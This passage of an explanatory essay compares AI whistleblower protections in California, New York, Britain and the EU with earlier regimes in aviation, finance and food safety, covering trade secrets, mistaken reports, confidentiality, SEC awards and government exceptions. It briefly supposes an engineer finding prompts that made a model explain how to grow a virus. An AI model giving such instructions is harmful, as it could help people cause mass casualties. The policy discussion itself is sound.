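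Employers worry about losing trade secrets, and Bullock and Arnold accept that a very broad law could let disgruntled employees hand valuable ones to competitors. This is a good reason to limit who can receive a report, and legislators have responded to the concern. California exempts whistleblower reports from public records requests and requires the Attorney General to "strongly consider" trade secrets before passing reports on. EU law lets people disclose a trade secret when that is necessary to reveal a breach, but forbids the authorities from using it for anything beyond dealing with the report.

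Security gives employers a stronger argument against unrestricted disclosure to the press. If the engineer published the prompts that made the model explain how to grow a virus, she could cause the harm she was trying to prevent. But a law could protect an employee who told the public that a model had failed a test, as long as she gave the method only to a regulator.

Employers also fear mistaken reports. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, warns that employees may have valid concerns without knowing the competing considerations behind a decision. A mistaken report becomes more likely as more people are able to raise an alarm. If 30 engineers test a harmless model and each independently has a 3% chance of wrongly concluding that it is dangerous, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of them will be wrong.

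A mistaken report to a competent regulator does much less harm than a mistaken headline, and may take only a few days of an expert's time. The laws also discourage careless or dishonest reports. All of them require some reasonable basis for the report, EU countries must penalise people who knowingly report falsehoods, and New York judges can make an employee with a baseless case pay the employer's legal fees. Even Debevoise tells companies to investigate vague or inflammatory complaints, because a legitimate concern may be hidden among them.

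### How this compares with what worked before

AI has some version of most of the protections that helped in other industries, but several are weak.

| Feature | Earlier example | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for reporting lawful dangers | Pilots could report hazards that broke no rule | Broad in New York and Britain, narrow in California, uncertain in the EU |
| Independent recipient | NASA, which cannot punish pilots | Attorney General and AI Office, which are independent of companies but also enforce the law |
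| Confidentiality | NASA removed pilots' names | A legal duty in the EU, weaker in California |
| Rewards | A share of the money recovered from fraud | Only for certain financial and corporate offences |
| Mandatory publication | Trial registers and results | California requires summaries, with redactions |
| A body that can publish without permission | Food Standards Agency | None with a legal right to see inside the companies |

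Pilots feared the Federal Aviation Administration, but an AI engineer usually fears her employer more than the Attorney General, so reporting to an agency that enforces the law is less of a problem for her. It is a bigger problem for a company deciding whether to report its own accident. NASA also had the advantage of analysts who understood aviation. The LawAI analysis argues that California's agencies still need access to similar expertise in AI.

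The two main systems, the EU's and California's, differ sharply on confidentiality. EU authorities must keep confidential the whistleblower's identity and anything that could reveal it, with exceptions for investigations and court cases. California keeps reports out of public records but, according to LawAI, does not require its external reporting channels to offer anonymity or confidentiality.

No reward programme pays people specifically for reporting a dangerous AI model. But an employee who reports one could qualify for an award from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if the company had misled its investors about the danger. If the SEC collected $40 million from a company that had hidden alarming test results from investors, the employee would receive $4 million to $12 million. The employee would get nothing for reporting a lawful release that the company had described honestly.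 The SEC's awards fell to $60 million in the 2025 financial year, which the law firm Debevoise calls a steep decline. The SEC also forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could then compare the published and full versions, much as lawyers compared the tobacco companies' memos with their advertisements. But the law does not require developers to register their tests in advance, so outsiders may not notice if a company leaves out a test with unwelcome results.

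The public will learn even less from whistleblowers' reports. From 2027 the Attorney General must give the legislature and governor an annual summary of these reports, but it can include only anonymous, combined information. Readers might learn that twelve employees had reported catastrophic risks, but not which models were involved. METR is more like the Food Standards Agency because Anthropic cannot veto its reports, but METR works inside Anthropic only because the company agreed to it.

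### When the pressure comes from a government

Whistleblower laws restrain employers, so they don't protect a company when a government punishes it for a warning. Anthropic had to rely instead on the Constitution and the limits of the government's powers when it challenged its supply-chain risk designations.

Governments have also written exceptions for themselves. SB 53 excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The European Union's directive does not cover many reports about defence procurement. If the engineer in California believed her company's model was too unreliable for a weapon the military was lawfully using, she could not report that as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Anthropic gave much the same warning about Claude before the government designated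 the company a supply-chain risk.
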